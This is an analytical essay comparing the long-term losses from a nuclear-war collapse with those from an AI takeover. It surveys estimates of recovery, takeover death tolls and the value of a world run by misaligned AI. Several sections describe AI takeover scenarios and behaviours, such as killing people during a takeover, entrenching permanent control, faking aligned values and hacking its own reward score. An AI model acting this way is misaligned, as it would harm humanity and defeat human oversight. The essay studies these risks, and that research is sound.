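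None of these places had to recover alone. The rest of Japan helped Hiroshima, and other cities kept and improved on Roman knowledge while Rome shrank. The worst known disasters were also much smaller, relative to the world's population, than a global collapse would be. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* put the toll of the Second World War at 2.6% of humanity and that of Genghis Khan's conquests at more than 10%, though the latter is very uncertain. History is therefore good evidence that regions recover, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if every region collapsed at once.

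The more direct argument for recovery is that survivors would have a head start. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, they would have libraries, machines to take apart and copy, and probably a few engineers and chemists. They would not have to domesticate wheat or cattle again, and they could take much of their metal from ruins instead of mines.

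Energy could be a bigger problem. Britain industrialised on coal close to the surface, and people have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach. A Happier World warns that without accessible coal, 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise. MacAskill (2022) knew of only one other detailed treatment of recovery, an essay by Lewis Dartnell, and said it also concludes that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult. Phosphate rock for fertiliser is a similar worry, since much of the phosphate people mined has washed from farms and sewers into lakes and seas.

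How serious a shortage of coal would be depends partly on how long survivors have. They could grow wood for charcoal and build dams and windmills, and would know from the start that electricity was worth having. It might take them a thousand years to do what Britain did in two hundred, but that would still be a recovery. The loss would be permanent only if the shortage blocked every route to recovery for as long as people survived, which is possible but seems much less likely than a long delay. Instructions left by the old civilisation would help less than one might hope, because many of them require materials that survivors would not have, such as cheap plastics.

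Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past collapses, considers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule them out. His view is compatible with a 0.1%, 1% or 5% chance of no recovery after a nuclear war.

### What a returning civilisation would be like

Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a world that recovered. That would make *l*, the loss after recovery, the most important part of the weight, but researchers have studied it even less than the chance of recovery.

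The simplest part of *l* is delay. If rebuilding took 1,000 years and the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century, the delay would reduce the expected future by about 10%, because humanity might die out before it had finished. But people who live by farming cannot engineer viruses or build new nuclear weapons. If they face only natural dangers, which Ord puts at about 1 in 10,000 per century, the same delay reduces the expected future by about 0.1%. Delay alone therefore probably matters little after a complete collapse, though it could matter more after a partial one if rival states stay poor but keep their weapons.

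Survivors' values could change for better or worse. The National Academies list panic, mass displacement, lasting trauma and the loss of civil liberties among the possible effects of a nuclear war. A long return to a mainly agricultural society might also bring back older institutions such as slavery. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, slaves made up around 10% to 20% of the population in many agricultural societies. Survivors would remember that slavery had once been illegal everywhere, but that memory might not last for centuries.

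On the other hand, people who had lived through the worst war in history, or grown up with stories about it, might take much more care to avoid another. It also matters who survives. In the largest modelled war, the food supply in the United States, Russia, China and France falls by at least 98%, compared with about two thirds in India. Australia and New Zealand would do best. A rebuilt civilisation might then inherit its values largely from countries that stayed out of the war. Nobody knows whether that would be an improvement, but there is no strong reason to assume that today's great powers have unusually good values.

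The remaining part of *l* is the increase in later existential risk. Its size can be roughly gauged from Ord's estimate that ruling out war between great powers would remove a tenth of this century's existential risk, which he puts at one in six. A tenth of that is about 1.7 percentage points, 17 times his figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war itself. If all of this came from full-scale nuclear wars with a 5% chance of happening, each would destroy about a third of long-term value. The true figure is surely lower, because great powers could fight without using nuclear weapons, and their rivalry can drive arms races even if they never fight. But if even a fifth of the 1.7 points came from the aftermath of nuclear wars, this would add about 7 percentage points to the war's weight, far more than the 1% that the worked example allows.

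### Recovery as a second attempt

Survivors who rebuild everything will eventually be able to destroy their civilisation again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a post about how each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. A recovered civilisation therefore still has to survive the dangers of advanced technology, including AI.

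Suppose that civilisation as it is now has a chance *s*₁ of getting past those dangers and reaching a good future if there is no war. After a war, survivors have a chance *q* of rebuilding, and the civilisation they build has a chance *s*₂ of getting past the same dangers. If success is equally valuable in both cases and failure is worth nothing, the weight of the war is

*w* = 1 − *q* × *s*₂/*s*₁

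| Chance of success without a war | Chance of rebuilding | Chance of success after rebuilding | Weight of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 59.4% | 2% |
| 60% | 99% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 99% | 66% | −9% |
| 10% | 99% | 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 99% | 15% | −49% |

The worked example's 2% holds only if the second attempt is almost exactly as promising as the first. If its chance of success is 50% instead of 60%, the war has a weight of 17.5%, even though recovery is nearly certain. AI is still the worse choice in the example, but a takeover now has to destroy more than 34% of long-term value for that to be true, up from 15%.

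The war's weight depends on the ratio between the two chances of success, so a given difference between them matters more for people who are pessimistic about the present. A difference of five percentage points changes the weight by about 5 percentage points for someone who gives today's civilisation a 95% chance, and by about 50 for someone who gives it a 10% chance.

A collapse also makes later collapses harder to recover from. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of success, a 30% chance of collapse and a 10% chance of extinction. Because resources run down, survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding after the first collapse, 60% after the second and none after the third. Humanity's chance of eventual success is then 79% before any collapse and 64% just after the first. The first collapse therefore has a weight of 19%, the share of the original chance that it removes. This is almost twice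 the 10% chance that nobody rebuilds after it.

### Whether a setback could buy time

The negative weights in the table mean that the war would be an improvement if only long-term value counted. Few people would say that of a war that kills billions, but the argument has some merit. AI may be dangerous mainly because companies and governments are building it faster than anyone can learn to make it safe. A collapse would end that race, and the people who rebuilt might be more careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, though he did not recommend a war to gain time.

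The main problem is that a collapse would stop safety research as well as AI development. The risk presumably depends on how well people understand an AI system by the time they can build it, not on how many years have passed. Survivors who recovered today's libraries would find instructions for building AI alongside the research on making it safe, so they could easily end up in the same position as before. The extra centuries would help only if people used them to become wiser or better at cooperating, and survivors would have more urgent things to do for most of that time.

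A war that did not cause a collapse could be worse still. The surviving states would keep some of their computers and most of their scientists, and would have new reasons to fear each other. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, expects catastrophes to make compromise between rivals harder and AI arms races more likely. In that case, the war would delay advanced AI by a few years at most and reduce the chance of developing it safely.

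A rebuilt civilisation would also need better odds than today's to make up for the risk that survivors never rebuild. If survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding and today's civilisation has a 60% chance of success, the rebuilt one would need a 67% chance just to break even. Nobody knows enough about a society that might exist in a thousand years to say that its chances would be seven points better. Governments that want more time could slow down AI development directly, which would leave existing safety researchers alive to use the extra time.

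## How many people would survive an AI takeover

The survivors of a nuclear war would face hunger and shortages, but nobody would be trying to stop them from rebuilding. After an AI takeover, people might have plenty of food and undamaged cities and still never regain control of their future. Weighing a takeover therefore means estimating both how many people would die and how likely the survivors would be to regain control.

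Takeover and extinction are separate events, but people often combine them in a single probability of "doom", a word that *Varieties of Doom* criticizes for mixing up several ideas. The worked example avoids this by listing deaths and lost long-term value separately. A takeover that kills everyone and a permanent one that kills nobody differ by 8 billion deaths, but they might destroy similar shares of long-term value. The example still needs a separate row for a failed takeover, which could kill a billion people and leave humans in control.

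### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power and asks what would happen to the people alive at the time. He guesses that about half of them would die on average, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

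Extinction here means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. Death includes changes to a person that they would consider about as bad as dying, such as an AI rewiring their brain to make them approve of it. It also includes uploading (copying a mind onto a computer), unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

Of the three causes of death Greenblatt considers, industrial expansion contributes the most. An AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would probably kill everyone as a side effect of building things. It might boil the oceans or take living things apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. That gives roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive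 exists and saves people. He raises this a little because the AI might care a lot about keeping humans alive (a 30% chance) or might not want to expand quickly. The result is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself could also kill people. An AI might spread a disease to win, or kill people afterwards so they couldn't threaten it. Weaker AI would have more reason to do this, because it would be less sure of winning otherwise. Greenblatt's main reason for expecting fewer deaths is that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that an AI whose power is steadily growing may still have little to gain from killing people, since the killing could provoke a stronger response.

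Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, which would harm humans more than machines. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, though the toll depends partly on how much soot the fires send into the stratosphere.

The remaining cause is that an AI might have a motive to kill people. Training might give the AI odd preferences about humans that it could satisfy by killing or remaking them, or the AI might harm them to carry out a threat against someone else. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but not negligible.

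| Cause | Chance that a large share of humanity dies | Chance that everyone dies | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | – | 5% | 25% |
| Motives to kill | 8% | 4% | – |
| All causes | – | About 25% | About 50% |

The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity to the average death toll and brings it to about half.

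This matches the 4 billion deaths in the worked example. Greenblatt later became less optimistic about industrial expansion and raised his estimates to a 35% chance that it kills most people and a 25% chance that it causes something like extinction. If his other numbers stayed the same, the average death toll would be about 55% of humanity, or 4.4 billion people. The AI path in the example would still be slightly better on deaths, because the average toll would have to reach 4.75 billion for the two paths to tie.

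### Whether slight concern would be enough

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the idea that an AI could keep humans alive using a tiny share of its resources. It could expand until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He expects this to delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more, though probably still under a billionth, while keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

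People spend more than a billionth of the world's yearly economic output (roughly $100,000) on protecting monkeys, but they have also destroyed much of the monkeys' habitat. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might prevent their extinction and still let many of them die.

An AI might develop concern for humans in training, or it might expect others elsewhere in the universe to reward it for sparing them. A reader of Redwood Research's version of the notes put the combined probability of all these reasons at 10% to 15% at most. Using 15% instead of Greenblatt's 85% leaves almost a 90% chance that the AI's concern would be missing or too weak, so most people would probably die.

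One objection is that a superintelligence might not spare humans even if doing so took a tiny share of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 0.00000005%. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse.

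A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave a similar example. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of an AI's resources could be a galaxy, and the AI might always have something it would rather do with a galaxy. Another commenter estimated that the roughly 8 tonnes of matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do as much computation in a second as all of today's computers could in 3 billion years.

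Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive. Whether AI will be like that seems to be the main crux. People refuse to kill for a galaxy because they think it is wrong to kill people who already exist, not because they have weighed the galaxy against the lives. If AI learns a similar attitude, how much it could gain by killing humans hardly matters, but there is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep that attitude.

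Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of the right kind of concern would be enough. But according to the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, he thinks even that much is as hard to produce as complete concern. He compares it to making a computer run Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11. The comparison only works if concern for humans has to be built deliberately. Greenblatt thinks a weak form could easily arise, as it did in humans.

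An AI's slight concern for humans might also fail to protect them if the AI were impatient and strongly averse to a month's delay. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Competition could be a bigger problem, because if several AIs were racing to expand, any that stopped to protect humans might fall behind. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ‘nice’?* suggests that such competition could remove small amounts of concern before AIs learned to coordinate. An AI might also never get around to protecting humans, much as human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities.

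Finally, an AI that acts on slight preferences may have many of them, and some could be bad for humans. It might want to fill the Earth with other intelligent life, or use the planet to maximise some measure of economic growth. Greenblatt replies that it could do this and still keep humans alive somewhere else, using few resources. This reply is weaker if the AI's preferences are about humans themselves. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it first, much as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. An AI might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

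### Whether everyone would die

That page accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. The book's online resources for its fifth chapter give two main reasons: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly.

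Soares replied to Greenblatt that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans as something like zoo animals at best. He doubted that weak preferences about humans would lead an AI to keep existing people as they are. He also doubted that an AI would save copies of people to sell to aliens, and thought most people would call much of that process death anyway. Greenblatt agrees that survivors would lose control, so the two disagree much more about how many people would die than about the long-term future.

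The book's confidence seems too high. Its objections make it doubtful that an AI would spare people just because keeping them alive would take few resources. But those objections depend on how a superintelligence's motives would work, and nobody has been able to observe a superintelligence. They also do not rule out an AI that spares people because it has learned not to kill them.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* expects an AI takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If the oceans started to heat up, people would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids can limit the damage from an attack until they fail, after which deaths could rise very quickly. Levin also compares a takeover to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have just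 the right force to kill half of the passengers.

Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. He concludes from this that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. In the worked example, this would raise expected deaths with AI to about 475 million, compared with 380 million without AI.

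However, the 89% average appears to leave out takeovers that kill almost nobody. Counting only the first two groups as takeovers, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second, gives the same figure, (29 + 4)/37 = 89%. If a tenth of the cases with few deaths were also takeovers, the average would fall to 76%. Levin's argument is a good reason to expect fewer intermediate death tolls, but the average still depends on how many takeovers kill almost nobody.

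### Whether survivors could regain control

Survivors of a collapse can keep trying to rebuild, but after a takeover, a more capable AI could stop every attempt. It would have a reason to, since humans who had built one superintelligence might build another that opposed it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans live very well on the resources an AI allows them but can never get more.

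An AI's rule might be permanent, even though few human governments last more than a few centuries. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, accepts in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of such lock-in was vague and had no detailed technical report to support it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

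Human rulers die, and their successors often want different things. An AI could avoid this with the backup copies and checks that MacAskill and Assadi describe. With no military rival, it would not be at risk of conquest, and it could spread its computers widely enough to survive natural disasters. A more powerful alien civilisation might still be able to defeat it.

This argument shows that permanent control is possible, but not that every takeover would achieve it. It assumes that an institution can build AI that reliably shares its goals. A misaligned AI exists because humans failed to do this, and it might have the same problem with its own successors. It could instead rely on exact copies of itself, but might then have to give up some improvements.

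A takeover could also be incomplete. If some governments kept their weapons, or other powerful AI systems remained on their side, humans might still be able to bargain. An AI that needed people to run power stations and chip factories would be vulnerable until it had enough robots. These cases are not strictly takeovers, because the AI does not hold effectively all power, but people living through one could find it hard to tell the difference.

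Some AIs might also want very little. In the 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, from Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt discusses AI that wants a high score on its tasks. It might break into its developer's computers, change its score and stop there. But he worries that developers would block the easy ways to cheat, which could leave them with AIs that make longer plans. An AI might also take over and then behave quite well. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt leaves out takeovers that turn out to be "basically fine" when he and Shlegeris discuss the chance of a catastrophically bad future.

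In the worked example, a good chance of regaining control after a takeover would not be enough for the AI path to break even. Suppose that a takeover destroys 90% of long-term value if it lasts, and nothing if humans regain control. Humans would have to regain control after five out of six takeovers to bring the average loss down to the break-even 15%. That is impossible with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, because the average loss would be 22.5% even if survivors always regained control.

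### How much the survival rate matters

Greenblatt does not think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what most people do. He says it makes little difference on typical worldviews whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people on average, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%.

For people who care mainly about the long term, whether humans survive a takeover matters little because survivors would control almost none of the future. Greenblatt judges the long-term future largely by how well it uses the resources of the reachable universe. Keeping humanity alive would use less than a billionth of them, so most of the value depends on what the AI does with the rest. Survival could still make a large difference if survivors were reasonably likely to regain control. If they had a 5% chance, increasing the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% would raise the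 average share of value lost in a takeover only from 86% to just under 90%.

The same range can reverse the result for anyone who counts deaths. In the worked example, expected deaths are 380 million without AI. With AI, they are 270 million if a takeover kills 25% of people and 478 million if it kills 90%.

But this is partly because the example gives a takeover only a 4% chance. In the podcast with Shlegeris, Greenblatt put it at about 35%. With that probability and the example's other numbers, AI would reduce expected deaths only if a takeover killed fewer than about 540 million people on average, or 7% of humanity. Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates are both far higher, so someone who accepts the 35% can reject the AI path in this example without settling their disagreement.

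## How much value a world run by misaligned AI could hold

The long-term loss from an AI takeover depends mostly on what the AI does with the resources it controls. In the worked example, building AI is the better choice only if a world run by misaligned AI would have more than 85% of the long-term value of a future without a catastrophe. Some researchers think such a world would be almost worthless, while others think it could be about as good as one run by humans.

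### Where the value could come from

A world run by misaligned AI could hold value if the AI itself has pleasant experiences. On views that count satisfied preferences whether or not anyone feels anything, it could also hold value if the AI gets what it wants. The number of agents matters too on those views, so a society of a trillion separate AIs with satisfied preferences could hold more value than a single AI that turned a galaxy into paperclips.

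The AI might also create other beings with good lives. Greaves points out that it would not have to be sentient (able to have experiences) to do so. Even if a non-sentient AI took over and humans died out, the result might not be an existential catastrophe. She thinks humans are special from an impartial point of view because of their intelligence and high capacity for well-being, and beings of another kind could have both.

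The AI might leave humans a share of the universe, though probably a tiny one. If value grows in proportion to resources, that share would preserve almost none of it. But if value has the low upper limit that MacAskill and Assadi consider, a single galaxy could hold more than enough people to nearly reach that limit. A takeover by a generous AI could then preserve most long-term value, but only if the survivors had much more freedom than animals in a zoo.

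Finally, the AI might pursue goals that people would endorse after long reflection, even though its developers intended something else. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an essay on whether the best future is one in which people deliberately hand important moral decisions to AI. One worry it discusses is that AI might not reflect enough on ethics. People can look into this before choosing to hand over control, but they would not have that chance in a takeover.

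### Why there might be almost no value

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If an AI shared every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the universe with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that people make this kind of mistake when they write down their values from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Image generators that learn from many photographs almost never leave it out. She adds that people would probably disagree somewhat about values even after long reflection, so a future controlled by an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other people.

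Small errors could still do a lot of damage if their effects multiply. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) discusses the value of the future as a product of several factors. Suppose there are five, which might include how free people are, how happy they are and how many exist. If an AI gets each factor 80% right, only about a third of the value is left. To preserve 85% of the value, it would have to get each one about 97% right.

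Grace also accepts that an AI might understand its situation and pretend to have learned the right values. Its real goals could then be almost anything. This exception matters here because an AI that has seized power is more likely than most to have been pretending.

Soares gave another reason for pessimism in 2022. He thinks human consciousness is largely an accident of evolution and that misaligned AI would probably lack it. To show that something can achieve goals without being conscious, he imagines a machine that acts at random and resets time whenever its actions fail to fill the universe with paperclips. The machine would eventually succeed, and might seem to defend its factories against attack, without having any thoughts.

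Soares is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly built superintelligences would be conscious. Even if all of them were conscious in the other 10% of cases, the chance that any one of them is conscious would be below 11%. If worlds run by unconscious AIs are worth nothing, worlds run by conscious ones would have to be almost eight times as good as a future without a catastrophe for the two paths in the worked example to tie.

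A world run by misaligned AI might hold little value even if it contained conscious beings. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that if an AI does not care about good lives, few will exist, because nobody is trying to produce them. The things it makes might happen to have some good experiences, but only a tiny fraction of what a deliberate effort could achieve. Greenblatt thinks that two agents who both want to create good experiences could easily disagree about which are best. By the standards of one, the other's efforts might be worth a hundredth as much for the same amount of computing. That would give a takeover a weight of at least 99%, even though the AI cared about experiences.

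### Soares's comparison with alien civilisations

Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven categories. The best is a strong utopia, in which civilisation achieves nearly all the value it could. A "meh" outcome is not much better than an empty universe, whether or not it contains a lot of conscious experience. A weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and the worst category, a strong dystopia, is close to the worst possible future.

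Soares expects misaligned superintelligence to lead almost always to an unconscious "meh" outcome, but he is more hopeful about aliens. For a future in which humans never build superintelligence, he gave a 20% chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe, a 50% chance that evolved aliens would take it, and a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would. The middle column of the table converts his odds for each outcome in this future into percentages. The last column excludes the cases where misaligned AI takes over, assuming that all 30% fall in the unconscious "meh" category.

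| Outcome | Humans never build superintelligence | The same, if humans or evolved aliens are in control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 3% | 4% |
| Weak utopia | 15% | 22% |
| Pretty good | 21% | 30% |
| "Meh", with much conscious experience | 15% | 22% |
| "Meh", with little or none | 42% | 18% |
| Weak dystopia | 3% | 4% |
| Strong dystopia | About 0% | About 0% |

Soares thinks the future would more likely than not be at least pretty good if humans or evolved aliens controlled it. He expects aliens to share some human values because evolution would have shaped them in similar ways, whereas developers train AI to do well at tasks the developers choose. He would welcome a future full of strange digital minds and does not want humans to stay as they are, but he objects to misaligned AI because it would probably do something boring with the universe.

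If he is right, a takeover has a weight of about 100%. The expected loss with AI in the worked example is then 4.6%, compared with 1.2% without it. The original version, which assumed that a takeover destroys 90% of long-term value, gave 4.2% with AI, so the higher weight makes little difference to the example.

Soares calls his numbers rough and off-the-cuff. He does not explain the theory of consciousness behind them, so his confidence is hard to assess. One reader gave misaligned AI a 60% chance of producing an unconscious "meh" outcome, a 10% chance of a conscious one and a 30% chance of a weak dystopia. The reader included dystopia because AI trained towards goals that resemble human ones might pursue distorted versions of them. These estimates still leave no probability for a good outcome, and including dystopias could push the weight above 100%.

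### Which AIs would be good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. A takeover by such an AI would then have a weight of at most 10%. The AI path in the worked example would have an expected loss of 1% or less, which would make it the better choice.

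Christiano calls an AI "aligned" only if it tries to do what its operators want. A misaligned AI could therefore ignore its operators completely and still do something valuable with the universe. A reader objected that an AI is aligned if people would be happy with what it does, but that is a broader definition than Christiano's.

Christiano's argument that good successors are possible starts from the golden rule. If humans met a weaker alien civilisation, many people would think it wrong to destroy it for its resources, and an unaligned AI might deserve similar consideration. He then describes a plan, which he admits is implausible, in which developers simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation appears, and hand it control of the real world when it has nearly reached their own level. If every civilisation did this, they would swap places, which seems better than each accepting a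 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit the plan by accepting a new world without giving up their own, so before giving a simulated civilisation control, Christiano would test whether it would hand over its own world to others.

The plan makes it plausible that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor. We can infer much less from it about takeovers, because the developers choose this AI for its kindness and give it power voluntarily.

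Christiano is very uncertain about the value of unaligned AI in general. His best guess is that letting it flourish on its own terms would recover 25% of the value that people lose by failing to build aligned AI, but he thought further reflection could lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%. At 25%, a takeover has a weight of 75% and the expected loss with AI is 3.6%, still three times the loss without it. At 90%, building AI is slightly better than not building it. Not building AI is better across most of his range in this example.

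He would strongly prefer aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that is probably a good successor. An aligned AI would let people think for as long as they liked about what is valuable and still hand over control later, whereas with an unaligned one they would have to get the decision right the first time. He sees good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard, and thinks the question deserves far more research than it has received.

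He also worries that people will sympathise with the wrong AIs. Optimists tend to compare AI to children, but he thinks a company such as PepsiCo is just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe in pursuit of something like profit, and if it were better than humans at seeming human, anyone who objected would look like a monster. People might also conclude from "we should care about this AI's welfare" that "we should be happy with whatever it does", even though an AI's welfare could matter when its plans for the universe were worthless.

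### Barnett's argument that humans may be no better

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that total utilitarians have no good reason to rank unaligned AI far below humans. He thinks AI could well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness probably evolved more than once. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by forms of information processing that advanced AI might share. A conscious AI's goals would not have to be admirable. Wanting a paperclip seems no sillier to Barnett than wanting a luxury watch, and fulfilling either desire could bring real satisfaction.

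Barnett also doubts that humans would use the universe very well. Few people are total utilitarians, and many would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with data centres full of happy digital minds. Apart from their own children, most of the conscious beings people deliberately create are animals raised for food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. An AI trained on human writing would learn human moral concepts, and might care more than humans do about creating good lives.

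Barnett concludes that alignment might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though he still supports it for the sake of people alive today. If a world run by misaligned AI is as good as a human one, a takeover has a weight of zero, and the expected loss with AI falls to 0.6%, half the loss without AI.

To reach that result, Barnett's argument needs a substantial chance that AI would do better than humans, in addition to a chance that it would do equally well. In a later discussion, he supposes for the sake of argument that unaligned AI has a 70% chance of being conscious. If unconscious worlds are worthless, the conscious ones would have to be about 21% better than a human future for the paths to have equal expected value. Barnett thinks this is possible, since AI minds might be designed to produce more well-being from the same energy.

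Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where the value would come from. He expects most of it to come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, even if they are few. Suppose that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to do this and the rest mainly want status. Those who want status might spend their money on land on Earth or on the most attractive stars, so the others could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. A human future could then be very good even if hardly anyone were a utilitarian.

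The question then becomes how much of the universe each kind of future would devote to good lives. If humans devoted 10% of their resources to good lives and misaligned AIs devoted 1%, a takeover would have a weight of 90%, the figure in the worked example. The AIs' share would have to be 8.5% for the paths to tie. The weight depends on the ratio between the two shares, and humans could be mostly selfish and still do ten times better than AI. Barnett is right, though, that human selfishness reduces the value at stake in a takeover.

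Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a simple model in which there are a million possible value systems and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. If resources are divided equally, humans would devote a thousandth of them to utilitarian ends. An AI whose values are drawn at random from the million would devote only a millionth on average, because its values will probably not include utilitarianism. The weight of a takeover is then 99.9%. This result depends on treating the AI's values as random, which Barnett rejects. He thinks "create lots of good experiences" is such a simple idea that many kinds of intelligent beings would arrive at it.

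Barnett also argued that the same worry applies to future humans. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, and later generations could abandon it. Shah accepted that this would be bad, but expected future humans to share much more with people today than an AI would. He thought some humans became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, all of which AI might lack. Pain helps humans learn, but AI systems are mainly trained by a separate process that measures their errors and adjusts them, so they may have no use for anything like pain.

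Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "unaligned" means. Barnett means AI that developers have trained to behave kindly and that ends up with somewhat different preferences from humans. Shah said he might agree with Barnett about such an AI, but would call that fairly successful alignment. The worked example concerns an AI that seizes effectively all power, which is a much less favourable case.

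Another reply is that aligned AI keeps more options open, since humans could later decide to create the AIs Barnett hopes for. He answers that keeping options open is valuable only if humans would choose well. That is fair, but a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals removes the chance of a good choice. Someone who shares Barnett's uncertainty therefore still has a reason to wait, unless waiting has other serious drawbacks.

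### Whether takeover by a person would be worse

A person or small group could also use AI to take over the world. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that this would be worse than a takeover by AI itself.

He first compares ordinary people with ordinary AIs. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and society cannot read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can monitor AI much more closely and reward it for being honest and kind, so he expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than most people do. He also thinks AI will have goals that humans can understand, because people and AI divide the world into similar concepts.

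But the comparison has to be between the people and the AIs that would actually seize power. A person who seizes power is probably unusually self-obsessed, and might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson thinks AI is less likely than such a person to be cruel for its own sake or to make disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid many mistakes by following an AI's advice. A human ruler might also have less reason to mistreat anyone once in power and surrounded by abundance.

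Critics of his argument say that most human rulers would at least want other people around to love or fear them, so humanity would survive and might one day recover its freedom. But a ruler with advanced AI might not need people even for company. AI could be funnier, friendlier and more obedient than any human courtier, and a ruler who cared little about others might replace most of them.

An obvious objection to optimism about AI is that a takeover is itself evidence that the AI has bad values. Suppose that 80% of superintelligent AIs have values as good as humanity's and 20% have worthless ones. If 2% of the good AIs and 12% of the bad ones seize power, the overall chance of a takeover is 4%, as in the worked example. But only 40% of the AIs that seize power have good values, so the weight of a takeover is 60% and the expected loss with AI is 3%. Even if 95% of all AIs had good values,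 the path with AI would be at least as good as the path without it only if bad AIs were no more than about 3.4 times as likely as good ones to seize power.

Davidson thinks a takeover is only moderately bad news about an AI's values, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on its willingness to accept correction and respect people's rights than on its long-term goals. Training might fail to produce that willingness and still give the AI a sincere concern for human welfare. One reply is that if alignment is hard, developers will probably fail at both. This seems at least partly right, since careless training would presumably damage both, and an AI that cared deeply about people would have some reason not to take away their future.

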